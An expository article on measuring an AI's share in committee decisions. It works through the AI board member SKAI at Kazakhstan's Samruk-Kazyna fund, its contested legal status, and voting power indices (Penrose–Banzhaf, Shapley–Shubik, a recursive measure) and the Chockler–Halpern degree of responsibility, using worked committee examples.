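# Measuring an AI's share in a group decision: voting power indices and degrees of responsibility

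## How an AI takes part in a committee's decision

Committees, boards, courts and parliaments decide by combining their members' votes, and there are two established ways to measure each member's share in a decision. Power indices measure how often a member could settle the outcome under the voting rule, before anyone has voted. Once the votes are cast, measures of responsibility can be used to assess how far one member's act brought about a particular result. Neither approach requires the voter to be human, so both apply to a committee that has an AI system among its members. At least one large institution now has such a committee.

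Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, with businesses in oil and gas, energy, transport and mining. The government is its sole shareholder and elects its board of directors. On 26 September 2025 the government elected an AI system called SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to that board. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as the region's first digital independent board member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and on internal and external regulations.

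*Board of Directors*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, lists eight board members: the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, as chairman; Nurlan Baibazarov, an economic aide to the president; Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive; the independent directors Wong Heang Fine, Mohamed Jameel Al Ramahi, Bolat Zhamishev and Luca Sutera; and SKAI. The list may soon be out of date. On 1 December 2026 the government appointed a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on the same day Tokayev criticised the fund's boards of directors as ineffective and called for comprehensive reform. The government has a month to prepare the measures.

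### What SKAI has done on the board

SKAI's first meeting took place in October 2025. According to the fund's account, Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% over nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and would comfortably exceed the plan for the year. The account does not mention a vote. The fund added that SKAI can make decisions on each agenda item, but did not describe what happened to any of them.

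According to the attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report (*Board of Directors and its Committees*), SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The board met 21 times that year and considered 79 issues. It decides by simple majority. The fund does not publish how any member, SKAI or human, voted on any of those issues.

There is even less evidence for 2026. The prime minister's office published accounts of the meetings on the fund's results for 2025 (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Olzhas Bektenov Holds a Meeting of the Board of Directors of Samruk-Kazyna*) and for January to July 2026 (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting*, 2026), and SKAI appears in neither. Its absence shows little, because the only board members named are Bektenov and Zhakupov. The public evidence establishes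 that SKAI attended meetings and presented figures, but it includes no record of SKAI voting.

### Whether SKAI is a member in law

Under Kazakhstan's company statute (Adilet, *On joint stock companies*, English text), only an individual may sit on a board of directors (Article 54), and directors may not transfer their functions to anyone else. A separate statute governs the fund Samruk-Kazyna, but Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, found nothing in that statute that overrides the rule about individuals. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund pointed to a provision under which its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov answers that this provision determines who elects the board, but not who is eligible to sit on it. His reading seems to fit the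 wording better, because if the power to elect overrode the eligibility rule, the government could presumably also elect a company to the board, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not allow.

In practice, the official counts of board members include SKAI. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange counted eight people on the board in *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) and again, after one member replaced another, in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). The board had seven human members both times, so the eighth "person" must be SKAI. It is less clear whether SKAI counts as an independent director. The fund announced it as an independent member, and Ospanov describes a stock-exchange filing that does the same, but the four independent directors counted in the sustainability report are all human.

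Boards in Kazakhstan can also decide by absentee ballot, without meeting. Ospanov asked who would sign SKAI's ballot in that case, and whether the signature would amount to the delegation that the law forbids. Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee meetings and five took place in person. SKAI took part in six of the 21, so at least one of those six must have been an absentee meeting. Somebody presumably submitted a ballot on SKAI's behalf, but the fund has not published who did so or what the ballot contained.

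### Voting, drafting and advising

An AI can take part in a committee's decision by voting, drafting or advising. Voting is the most visible of these roles and possibly the least common. An AI that drafts writes the proposal or the list of options on which others vote. An AI that advises gives the voters information, forecasts or a recommendation. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, chose the advising role when it created a board observer's position for an AI called Aiden Insight. According to Ospanov, Aiden Insight follows the discussion live and offers analysis and recommendations.

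One system can hold more than one of these roles. SKAI formally has a vote, but most of what the fund has published about it describes an adviser's work. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as a platform that has been used in the board's work since September 2025 and that analyses past decisions and the investment portfolio. The fund also plans to extend a related assistant to the companies it owns, and wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions within two years. If the human directors tend to follow SKAI's analysis, its effect on the board could be far larger than one vote in eight, and a count of votes would not show the extra influence.

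In *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a research project from Beijing, AI systems both drafted the candidates and voted on them, and the numbers are public. The project used a mixed electorate of people and AI agents to pick the ten most important scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the ten most important scientific questions for 2026. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, wrote all the candidates, each proposing 100 for each list. The same models then voted to cut each list from 600 candidates to 100 before any human voted.

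Next, a mixed electorate of 30 people at graduate-student level and 70 AI agents voted with equal weight to reduce the 100 candidates to 30. GPT-5 ran all 70 agents, each with its own assigned specialisation and background. In the second round, ten professors and 30 further agents chose ten finalists, with each human vote counting seven times as much as an AI vote. The AI agents' share of the voting weight therefore fell from 70% in the first round to 30% in the second. Zhao and colleagues found that agents and experts agreed closely about past breakthroughs but less about future questions, where the humans cared more about practical infrastructure such as evaluation standards.

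The first round used approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the 30 candidates with the most approvals went through. No fixed number of approvals guaranteed a place, since the cut-off depended on how the other candidates fared. One agent's approval could change the result only for a candidate at the line between 30th and 31st place. Most of the theory of voting power deals with a simpler case, a single proposal that either passes or fails, so treating the round as a committee with a 70% AI majority would be misleading.

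### Simple voting games

A *simple voting game* is a voting rule defined by its *winning coalitions*, the sets of yes-voters that are enough to pass a proposal. Every member must vote yes or no. The usual conditions are that a proposal passes if everyone supports it, fails if nobody does, and still passes if more members join a winning coalition.

Many voting rules can be described by the members' weights and a quota. A member's *weight* is the number of votes that member casts, and the *quota* is the total needed to pass a proposal. If member *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and the quota is *q*, a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least *q*. The standard shorthand for such a rule is [*q*; *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>*].

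With all eight members voting, and leaving aside any tie-breaking rule, Samruk-Kazyna's board is the game [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. If the courts held that SKAI is not a member, the game would become [4; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The two games can give different results. For example, if the seven humans split four to three in favour of an investment, the seven-member board would approve it, but the eight-member board would approve it only if SKAI also voted yes, since a no would leave the vote tied at four all.

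A hypothetical committee has five members: four people, A, B, C and D, and one AI. Each has one vote, and three votes pass a proposal, so the game is [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The members can form 32 sets of yes-voters, counting the empty one. Ten of these have exactly three members, five have four and one has all five, which makes 16 winning coalitions.

Reducing an AI's share of the votes may not reduce its voting power. Suppose the organisation behind this hypothetical committee is uneasy about the AI and gives it one vote, while each of the four people gets two. A proposal now needs five of the nine votes to pass. Three people have six votes, and two people with the AI have five, so either group can pass a proposal. Two people alone have four votes, and one person with the AI has three, so neither pair can. Any three members can still pass a proposal and no two can, just as when everyone had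 equal votes. The AI therefore still has the same voting power as each person, because voting power depends on which coalitions can win.

### Two votes, one rule

In this example, each member again has one vote, and the committee votes on two proposals. The AI votes yes on both, and both pass.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | AI | Result | Result if only the AI had voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
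| First | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5–0, passes | 4–1, passes |
| Second | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 3–2, passes | 2–3, fails |

A vote is *critical* if reversing it, with all other votes held fixed, would reverse the outcome. The AI's vote is critical in the second case but not in the first. A's and B's votes on the second proposal are also critical, for the same reason. C's and D's votes are not, because if either had switched to yes, the proposal would still have passed, 4–1 instead of 3–2. A no vote can also be critical. If the second proposal had failed by two votes to three, any one of the three members who voted no could have made it pass by switching.

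The rule was the same on both occasions, and so was the AI's formal power, which is the power the rule gave it before anyone voted. The difference lies entirely in how the others voted. Asking how much of the decision was due to the AI can therefore mean two things. The *ex ante* question is how much the rule lets a member affect what the committee decides, before the votes are known. Power indices measure this, and they give the same value for both proposals. The *ex post* question is how much of a particular outcome is due to that member, given the votes actually cast.

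For the ex post question, the critical-vote test works well enough on the second proposal but gives an odd result on the first. No vote in a 5–0 decision is critical, since each of the five members could truthfully say that the proposal would have passed without their vote. If only critical votes counted, no member would bear any responsibility for a proposal that the committee passed unanimously. The degree of responsibility, which the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined, deals with such cases by giving partial credit to votes that were not critical but would have been if some other votes had been different.

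Holding the votes of A, B, C and D fixed also assumes that the AI did not influence them, an assumption that matters more for an AI than for most members. If A and B voted yes on the second proposal because the AI had recommended it, the 3–2 tally understates the AI's part in the result.

Answering the ex ante question for SKAI requires only the voting rule and a settled list of members. The fund has published the rule, but the law leaves it unclear whether one name belongs on the list. Answering the ex post question requires the votes, which the fund has not published.

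## Power before the vote: the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

An organisation that gives an AI a seat on a committee chooses the members, how many votes each has and how many votes a proposal needs, but not how the members will vote. The best reason to measure an AI's share from the rules is that regulators and shareholders can hold the organisation accountable for the rules it chose, and can do so before the committee has approved anything harmful. The power attached to the seat also stays the same if a supplier replaces the model behind it, even though the new model may vote quite differently.

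*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) compares power of this kind with equality before the law. In 1995 the European Union gave its four largest member states ten votes each in the Council of Ministers. This equalised only the part of their power that comes from the voting rule. They could not be expected to have equal influence, which also depends on diplomatic skill and how strongly each government feels about an issue. Likewise, an organisation that gives an AI one vote in five cannot control how far the other members defer to it, but it is responsible for the power that the rule grants.

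A member's number of votes is a poor guide to its power. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. The other five members had four, four, four, two and two votes, so any combination of them had an even total. That total could never be 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result. The same thing could happen to an AI. If four people on a committee have two votes each and the AI has one, the AI has as much power as each person when a proposal needs five votes, but none when it needs six.

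Quotas are also easier to change than weights, which often reflect a hard-won agreement. The International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors usually decides by 50% of the votes and needs 85% for some important issues. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates that a quota of 58% or 59% would bring the voting power of the 191 member countries closest to their weights.

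### How the measures came about

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the first scientific measure of voting power to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist. The United Nations was new, and Penrose wanted a fair way to divide votes in a world assembly among countries of different sizes. He reasoned that more powerful voters are on the winning side more often. Even a voter with no power would be on the winning side half the time by luck, so he measured power by how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half.

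Few people noticed Penrose's work. In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index, derived from Shapley's work on how cooperating players might divide their winnings. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently reinvented much of Penrose's approach while criticising weighted voting in US legislatures. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome. The sociologist James Coleman arrived at the same idea again in 1971, but separated a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it.

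### The two formulas

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote is critical when every combination of votes is equally likely. For member *i* of a committee with *n* members, it is

*ψ<sub>i</sub>* = *η<sub>i</sub>* / 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>

where *η<sub>i</sub>* is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if *i* left, and 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> is the number of ways the other members can vote. In the hypothetical five-member committee with equal votes, the AI's vote is critical when exactly two of the four people vote yes. There are six ways to choose those two people and 16 ways for the four to vote, so the AI's power is 6/16 = 0.375.

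The Shapley–Shubik index uses the same coalitions but gives them different weights. The members join a yes coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and the index is the share of orders in which member *i* is the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one:

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ (*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!

The sum runs over the winning coalitions that would lose without *i*, and *s* is the size of each. The factorials count the orders in which the other *s* − 1 members of the coalition come first, then *i*, then everyone else. For the AI, each of the six coalitions has three members and contributes 2! × 2! / 5! = 4/120, so the total is 24/120 = 1/5. This is because the AI turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third, and it is equally likely to join in any of the five places.

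Penrose's measure, a member's chance of being on the winning side when everyone votes at random, equals (1 + *ψ<sub>i</sub>*)/2. This is 0.6875 for the AI with a full vote and 0.5 for a member without any power. An organisation could therefore overestimate its AI's power if it judged by how often the AI sides with the majority.

The measures also apply to real boards whose votes are secret. On Samruk-Kazyna's eight-member board, SKAI's vote is critical when exactly four of the other seven members vote yes. This happens in 35 of the 128 combinations of their votes, so SKAI and each human director have a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of about 0.27. If SKAI is not legally a member, each of the seven humans has a measure of 20/64, or about 0.31.

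Many studies rescale the Penrose–Banzhaf measures so that they add up to one. In the five-member committee this normalised Banzhaf index is 1/5, the same as the Shapley–Shubik index, but it hides the total amount of power. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover that fits the arrival of an AI member well, three voters who must be unanimous each have a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If a fourth voter joins and the quota stays at three, the measure rises to 3/8 while the normalised index falls to 1/4. Each original member can now be outvoted but has become more powerful, because their vote is more often critical. Judged by the normalised index alone, they would seem to have lost power.

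### Coin flips and a shared probability

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the gap between 0.375 and 0.2 can be explained by two models of how people vote. In the first, each member votes yes or no independently, as if by flipping a coin. In the second, all members have the same probability *p* of voting yes on a given proposal, but *p* is unknown and could equally well lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A proposal with a high *p* appeals to everyone, and one with a low *p* to hardly anyone. The models give very different chances for the number of people, out of four, who vote yes:

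| People voting yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| One shared, unknown *p* | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The AI's vote is critical only when exactly two of the four people vote yes. If each person votes by coin flip, this even split is the most likely result, with a probability of 0.375. If they all vote yes with a shared probability *p*, the chance of an even split is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which is less than 0.05 when *p* is 0.9. Averaged over all values of *p*, the chance is exactly 1/5, the same as for a unanimous yes.

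The shared probability may look more realistic, particularly for members who read the same papers before a meeting, because it makes their votes tend to agree even if nobody influences anybody else. But Felsenthal and Machover object that it treats the voters like "identical clones", which is an assumption about the voters as well as the rule. In their view, the Shapley–Shubik index is not a purely a priori measure when it rests on this model.

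The original account of the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that members join in support of every proposal in a random order, which real members do not do. Shapley and Shubik themselves called the scheme "just a convenient conceptual device", according to Felsenthal and Machover (2000) in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, examine a more natural version, in which members vote yes or no in a random order and the pivotal member is the one whose vote secures the majority or makes it impossible. The index still gives each member's chance of being pivotal, as long as the votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping members' names would not change the probability of any pattern of votes. An AI that approved far more proposals than its human colleagues would break this condition. Somebody is always pivotal in a roll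 call, even in a 5–0 vote where no vote is critical, which is why the Shapley–Shubik values add up to one.

The choice between the models matters most when one large voter faces many small ones. Petróczy considers a voter with 20% of the weight, a 50% threshold and 300 small voters of equal weight. The large voter's normalised Banzhaf index is 99.9%, but its Shapley–Shubik index is 25%. If the small voters flip coins, their votes split almost evenly and the large voter almost always decides the result. With a shared *p*, they often vote so heavily one way that the large voter cannot change the result.

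### Influence or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two measures come from different ideas of power. They distinguish *I-power*, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, from *P-power*, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Penrose was measuring I-power, while Shapley and Shubik were estimating P-power, which assumes that members vote to be on the winning side and make binding deals about how to divide the prize.

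Coleman had already complained that most collective decisions are not like this. Passing a law or approving an investment affects everyone, including those who voted against it, and the winners usually cannot divide the consequences among themselves. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention, where the delegations that back the successful candidate may expect rewards. Felsenthal and Machover add that the prize idea makes no sense if voting is secret, because nobody could check who had kept to the deal.

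For an AI that gains nothing from winning, influence is a better fit than a share of the prize. The people affected by the committee's decision want to know whether the AI could have changed it. There could be exceptions here too. If a committee were choosing a software supplier and the AI's developer was bidding, the developer would stand to gain from the AI's vote, even though the AI would not.

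The difference also shows up when an organisation changes the quota. In the hypothetical five-member committee, the AI's values are:

| Votes needed | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.154 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.032 |

The Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/5 because five equal members would expect equal shares under any of these rules. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls because, when unanimity is required and members vote by coin flip, some other member nearly always blocks the proposal anyway. That low figure could mislead an organisation worried about an AI veto. Coleman's two measures, in the last two columns, are more informative. The power to prevent action is the chance that the AI's vote is critical given that the proposal passes,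 and it can also measure responsibility for a decision. The power to initiate action is the chance that the AI's vote is critical given that the proposal fails. Under unanimity, every member, including the AI, can stop any proposal but has almost no power to get one through.

### An AI that only breaks ties

An organisation wary of giving an AI a full vote might let it vote only when the people are deadlocked. Suppose four people vote and the AI decides if they split two–two. This rule has the same winning coalitions as a committee of five equal members with a quota of three, although the AI's role sounds much smaller than a fifth seat. Under both rules, three or more people can pass a proposal without the AI's support, two people need its support, and one person cannot pass a proposal even with it.

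The AI settles the matter in the same six of the 16 cases whether it is a tie-breaker, which votes only in those six, or a full member, which votes in all 16. Its Penrose–Banzhaf measure is therefore 6/16, or 0.375, in either role. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, regard this kind of consistency as a minimum requirement. They call it *iso-invariance*, meaning that two games with the same structure must give the same power to members in the same position.

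Surprisingly, adding the AI gives it power without taking any from the people, at least by this measure. If the four people decided alone and ties counted as rejections, each person's vote would be critical when exactly two of the other three voted yes. The probability of that is 3/8, or 0.375, the same as with the AI as tie-breaker. Adding the AI does raise the share of vote combinations that pass a proposal, from five in 16 to half. Each person's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 1/4 to 1/5, because that index always divides a total of one among the voters.

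### Two seats that run the same model

In a second hypothetical committee, two of the five seats go to AIs that run the same model and always vote alike. Each seat still has one vote, but the committee acts as if it had four members, one of them with two votes, so the game is [3; 2, 1, 1, 1].

The pair's vote is critical when one or two of the three people vote yes, since it then decides whether the proposal passes. This happens in six of the eight combinations of the people's votes, so the pair has a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 0.75. A person's vote is critical only when the other two people both oppose the pair, which happens in two of the eight combinations of the others' votes. Each person's power falls from 0.375 to 0.25 because the two AI seats no longer disagree with each other and leave a human vote to settle the matter.

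The Shapley–Shubik index gives a similar result. The pair turns a losing coalition into a winning one if it joins second or third of the four, so its index is 1/2, and each person's is 1/6. Before the two seats voted alike, every member's index was 1/5.

The pair's power of 0.75 is the sum of its two members' separate powers of 0.375, but this addition does not work in general for larger blocs. If three of the five seats ran the same model, the sum would be 1.125, which is impossible for a probability. The three would in fact have a power of 1, and the two people would have none. Felsenthal and Machover explain that these probabilities cannot simply be added because two members' votes can both be critical at once. They found a related mistake in a dispute about four Mediterranean members of the EU. Critics had asked why these governments would ever vote as a bloc when doing so would lower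 their combined normalised index from about 0.32 to 0.247. But their Penrose–Banzhaf measure as a bloc would have been 0.355, more than the 0.325 obtained by adding their separate measures.

In this theory, a *bloc* is a lasting merger of several voters into one, not a group that happens to agree on a proposal. Two seats held by the same model may not form a bloc, because they could receive different instructions or information, as the GPT-5 agents in the HybridQuestion project did. The values of 0.75 and 0.25 apply only if the two seats always vote alike, which an organisation could test before assigning them.

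### The objection that real votes are not coin flips

In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out that the values of power indices depend on a statistical model of voting, though people often treat the indices as mathematical definitions. The model usually treats each vote as a coin flip, an assumption that can be checked against real votes. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this model on US and European elections and rejected it.

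If voters flip coins, the chance that one vote is decisive is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so making an electorate 100 times larger cuts each voter's chance to a tenth. In the election data, the chance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters itself, which would cut it to a hundredth. Gelman and colleagues concluded that the classical indices exaggerate the power of voters in large jurisdictions, and that giving jurisdictions votes in proportion to their size is "basically fair". Straffin's shared probability comes closer to the data on this point, since it makes a vote's chance of being critical exactly 1/*n* when an odd number *n* of equal members decide by majority.

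These results come from elections, and a committee of five may behave differently. But the coin-flip model could easily be wrong for a committee too. If each of the four people independently approves 90% of proposals, the AI's vote is critical about 5% of the time, compared with 37.5% under the coin-flip model.

Felsenthal and Machover accept that a priori power does not describe how known voters will behave on known issues. They say it is meant for judging the rule, which they treat as an "empty shell". A constitution that suits the preferences of today's members could be a poor one in a few years, after governments and their alliances have changed. Its designers should therefore set aside what they know about the members, which they can do by treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover also see a priori power as a benchmark. If an AI's vote is critical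 far less often than 37.5% of the time, the difference must come from how the members vote, because the rule has not changed.

The reply works well when the question is whether an organisation gave its AI too much power, but it does not make 0.375 an estimate of how often the AI settled a decision last year. The reply is also weaker for AI members than for governments. The designers of the EU's rules could not know who would be governing Spain in ten years, but an organisation usually knows which model it is about to seat and can test how it votes. Ignoring that information is sensible when comparing rules but would be strange when deciding whether to appoint the AI.

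The indices have some experimental support in the setting they were designed for. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, a laboratory study, gave people blocks of votes and let them bargain in supervised online chat rooms, with most other political influences removed. Two standard power indices reflected the power that came with the blocks, but the share of votes did not. Because the participants were trading votes, the study is better evidence about bargaining power than about the influence of an AI that makes no deals.

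### Credit for votes that were not critical

Abizadeh and Vetta have a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone did flip coins. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts only critical votes, so nobody gets credit for a 5–0 decision. They argue that everyone who votes for a unanimous result helps to cause it and deserves partial credit.

Their *recursive measure* gives each member a score for every combination of votes. A member whose vote is critical scores 1, and a member on the losing side scores 0. For anyone else, the calculation switches one member of the winning side at a time, keeps the cases in which the outcome stays the same, and averages the member's scores in those cases. In a 3–0 vote under majority rule, each of the three possible switches leads to 2–1. Each member has a critical vote in two of these cases and is on the losing side in the third, and so scores 2/3.

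The same method works for the committee of four people and an AI. If the AI is on the winning side, it scores 1 in a 3–2 vote, 3/4 in a 4–1 vote and 3/5 in a 5–0 vote. The last figure is the chance that the AI would be among the final three if supporters dropped out at random until only a bare majority remained. Averaging over all 32 combinations of votes gives the AI a recursive measure of 0.6. The three measures compare as follows:

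| Member | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five equal members | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Two AI seats that always vote alike | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.844 |
| Each person on the committee with those two seats | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.438 |

All three measures agree about who gains and who loses when two seats run the same model. They differ more seriously once some members have a veto. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) proposes five conditions that a reasonable measure should meet in such cases. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, and the recursive measure meets all five.

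In a committee of three that must be unanimous, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives each member a power of 1/4, where a dictator has 1. Abizadeh and Vetta think each member should have at least a third of a dictator's power, because the three together can do whatever they like and each can block everything. They also argue that a bloc made up entirely of members with vetoes should not have more power than its members had in total before they merged. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails both conditions, since 1/4 is less than a third and merging the three raises their total power from 3/4 to 1. The recursive measure satisfies both by giving each member 5/12.

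One condition that the Shapley–Shubik index fails is that adding a member with a veto should not change the existing members' relative power. Suppose that a chair has two votes, two ordinary members have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. The chair's index is four times that of an ordinary member. If the organisation adds an AI whose approval every proposal needs, and changes nothing else, the ratio becomes five to one. It is hard to see why the AI's veto should favour the chair, since the AI can block any member equally. The Penrose–Banzhaf ratio is three to one with or without the AI.

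The score of five out of five depends partly on which conditions one accepts. Felsenthal and Machover had proposed another condition, about the share of total power that a member with a veto should have, and both the Penrose–Banzhaf and recursive measures fail it. Abizadeh and Vetta reject that condition because they think it concerns a vote's value to someone trying to buy it, not its power. They may well be right, but the argument again depends on whether power means influence or a share of a prize.

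## Responsibility after the vote: the Chockler–Halpern measure

Suppose the hypothetical committee of four people and an AI approves a loan by three votes to two, with the AI voting against it, and the loan ruins the borrower. All five members have the same voting power, but responsibility normally depends on what somebody did, so nobody investigating the loan would hold the AI as responsible as the three members who approved it.

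Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) point out in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* that when a shared plan fails, knowing who was responsible helps the team reassign tasks and decide whom to trust in future. An organisation with several AI members could use their voting records in the same way, to decide which ones to retrain or remove.

### The but-for test

To decide whether an act caused an injury, courts often ask whether the injury would have happened but for the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. A critical vote in a committee is one that passes this test, so by this standard a 6–5 election victory has six causes and an 11–0 victory has none.

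In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern concede that this may not seem so bad in an election, since people do speak of the cause of a landslide as "diffuse". The test fails more clearly in a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. The but-for test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, although her rock broke it.

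Both cases can be handled by asking whether the outcome would have depended on the act in slightly different circumstances. If five of the 11 voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the remaining six votes would have been critical. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle's shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw. But imagining that Suzy had not thrown could make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, so the definition has to limit which circumstances may change.

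### Structural equations

Chockler and Halpern start from a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It describes a situation by a set of variables and by equations that show how some of them depend on others. For the five-member committee, let *V*<sub>AI</sub> be 1 if the AI votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and likewise for A, B, C and D. The outcome *O* is 1 if the proposal passes:

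*O* = 1 if *V*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub> + *V*<sub>C</sub> + *V*<sub>D</sub> + *V*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ 3, and *O* = 0 otherwise.

The votes and the outcome are *endogenous* variables, meaning the model determines their values. Whatever led the members to vote as they did is *exogenous*, or settled outside the model, and a particular setting of the exogenous variables is a *context*. The equations run in only one direction, so changing a vote can change the outcome, but if a court later annulled the decision, the votes would not change.

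To find out what would have happened if the AI had voted no, the analyst sets *V*<sub>AI</sub> to 0, keeps the other equations and solves the model again. No member's vote depends on another's in this model. If A always copied the AI, the model would need the equation *V*<sub>A</sub> = *V*<sub>AI</sub>, and changing the AI's vote would change A's too.

### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

An act *X* = *x* is a cause of an outcome *φ* in a model *M* and context *u* if it meets three conditions, AC1, AC2 and AC3. Below, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ means that the formula after it is true in that model and context. Square brackets contain the variables the analyst sets by hand, and ¬*φ* means that the outcome does not happen.

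AC1 requires that the act and the outcome both happened:

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ *φ*

AC2 requires a way of dividing the endogenous variables into two groups, *Z* (which includes *X*) and *W*, and some values *x*′ and *w*′ that pass two tests:

(a) (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*′] ¬*φ*

(b) (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*′, *Z*′ ← *z*\*] *φ*, for every subset *Z*′ of *Z*

Test (a) is the but-for test in changed circumstances. It requires that, with *W* set to *w*′, a different act would have prevented the outcome. Test (b) checks that the changed circumstances would not by themselves have prevented the outcome. The outcome must still happen with the original act, even if the analyst returns any of the variables in *Z* to their actual values *z*\*.

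AC3 requires that the cause contain nothing superfluous, so that "voting yes and sneezing" does not count as a cause of the proposal's passing.

The AI's vote in a 5–0 decision meets all three conditions. Let *W* consist of C's and D's votes, and set both to no. If the AI also votes no, the proposal fails by two votes to three, as (a) requires. If the AI votes yes, the proposal passes by three to two, and it still passes if any of the other votes are returned to yes, as (b) requires.

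Test (b) also rules out Billy's throw, provided that the model records whether each rock hits the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, so (a) is satisfied. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Test (b) requires the bottle to shatter even with that fact restored, and it would not.

### The degree of responsibility

Causation of this kind is all or nothing, so every yes vote is a cause in both an 11–0 and a 6–5 decision. Chockler and Halpern distinguish the two by counting how much would have to change before a vote became critical. If *k* is the smallest number of variables in *W* that must take new values for AC2 to hold, the degree of responsibility of the act for the outcome is

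1/(*k* + 1)

and it is 0 if the act was not a cause at all. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501. In a 6–5 vote nobody else needs to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1 and each of the five losing voters has 0.

The same count for the five-member committee gives:

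| Vote on a proposal that passes | Other votes that must change | Each yes voter | Each no voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the proposal fails, the no voters bear responsibility. The AI that opposed the ruinous loan therefore gets 0, and its three colleagues get 1 each.

When members have equal votes and a proposal passes with *y* yes votes against a quota of *q*, each yes voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*y* − *q* + 1). Under a unanimity rule, every member is fully responsible for each approval, because any of them could have stopped it. On Samruk-Kazyna's board, a unanimous decision would give each member a degree of 1/4. The doubt about SKAI's legal status would not affect this figure, because eight votes with a quota of five and seven votes with a quota of four both exceed the quota by three.

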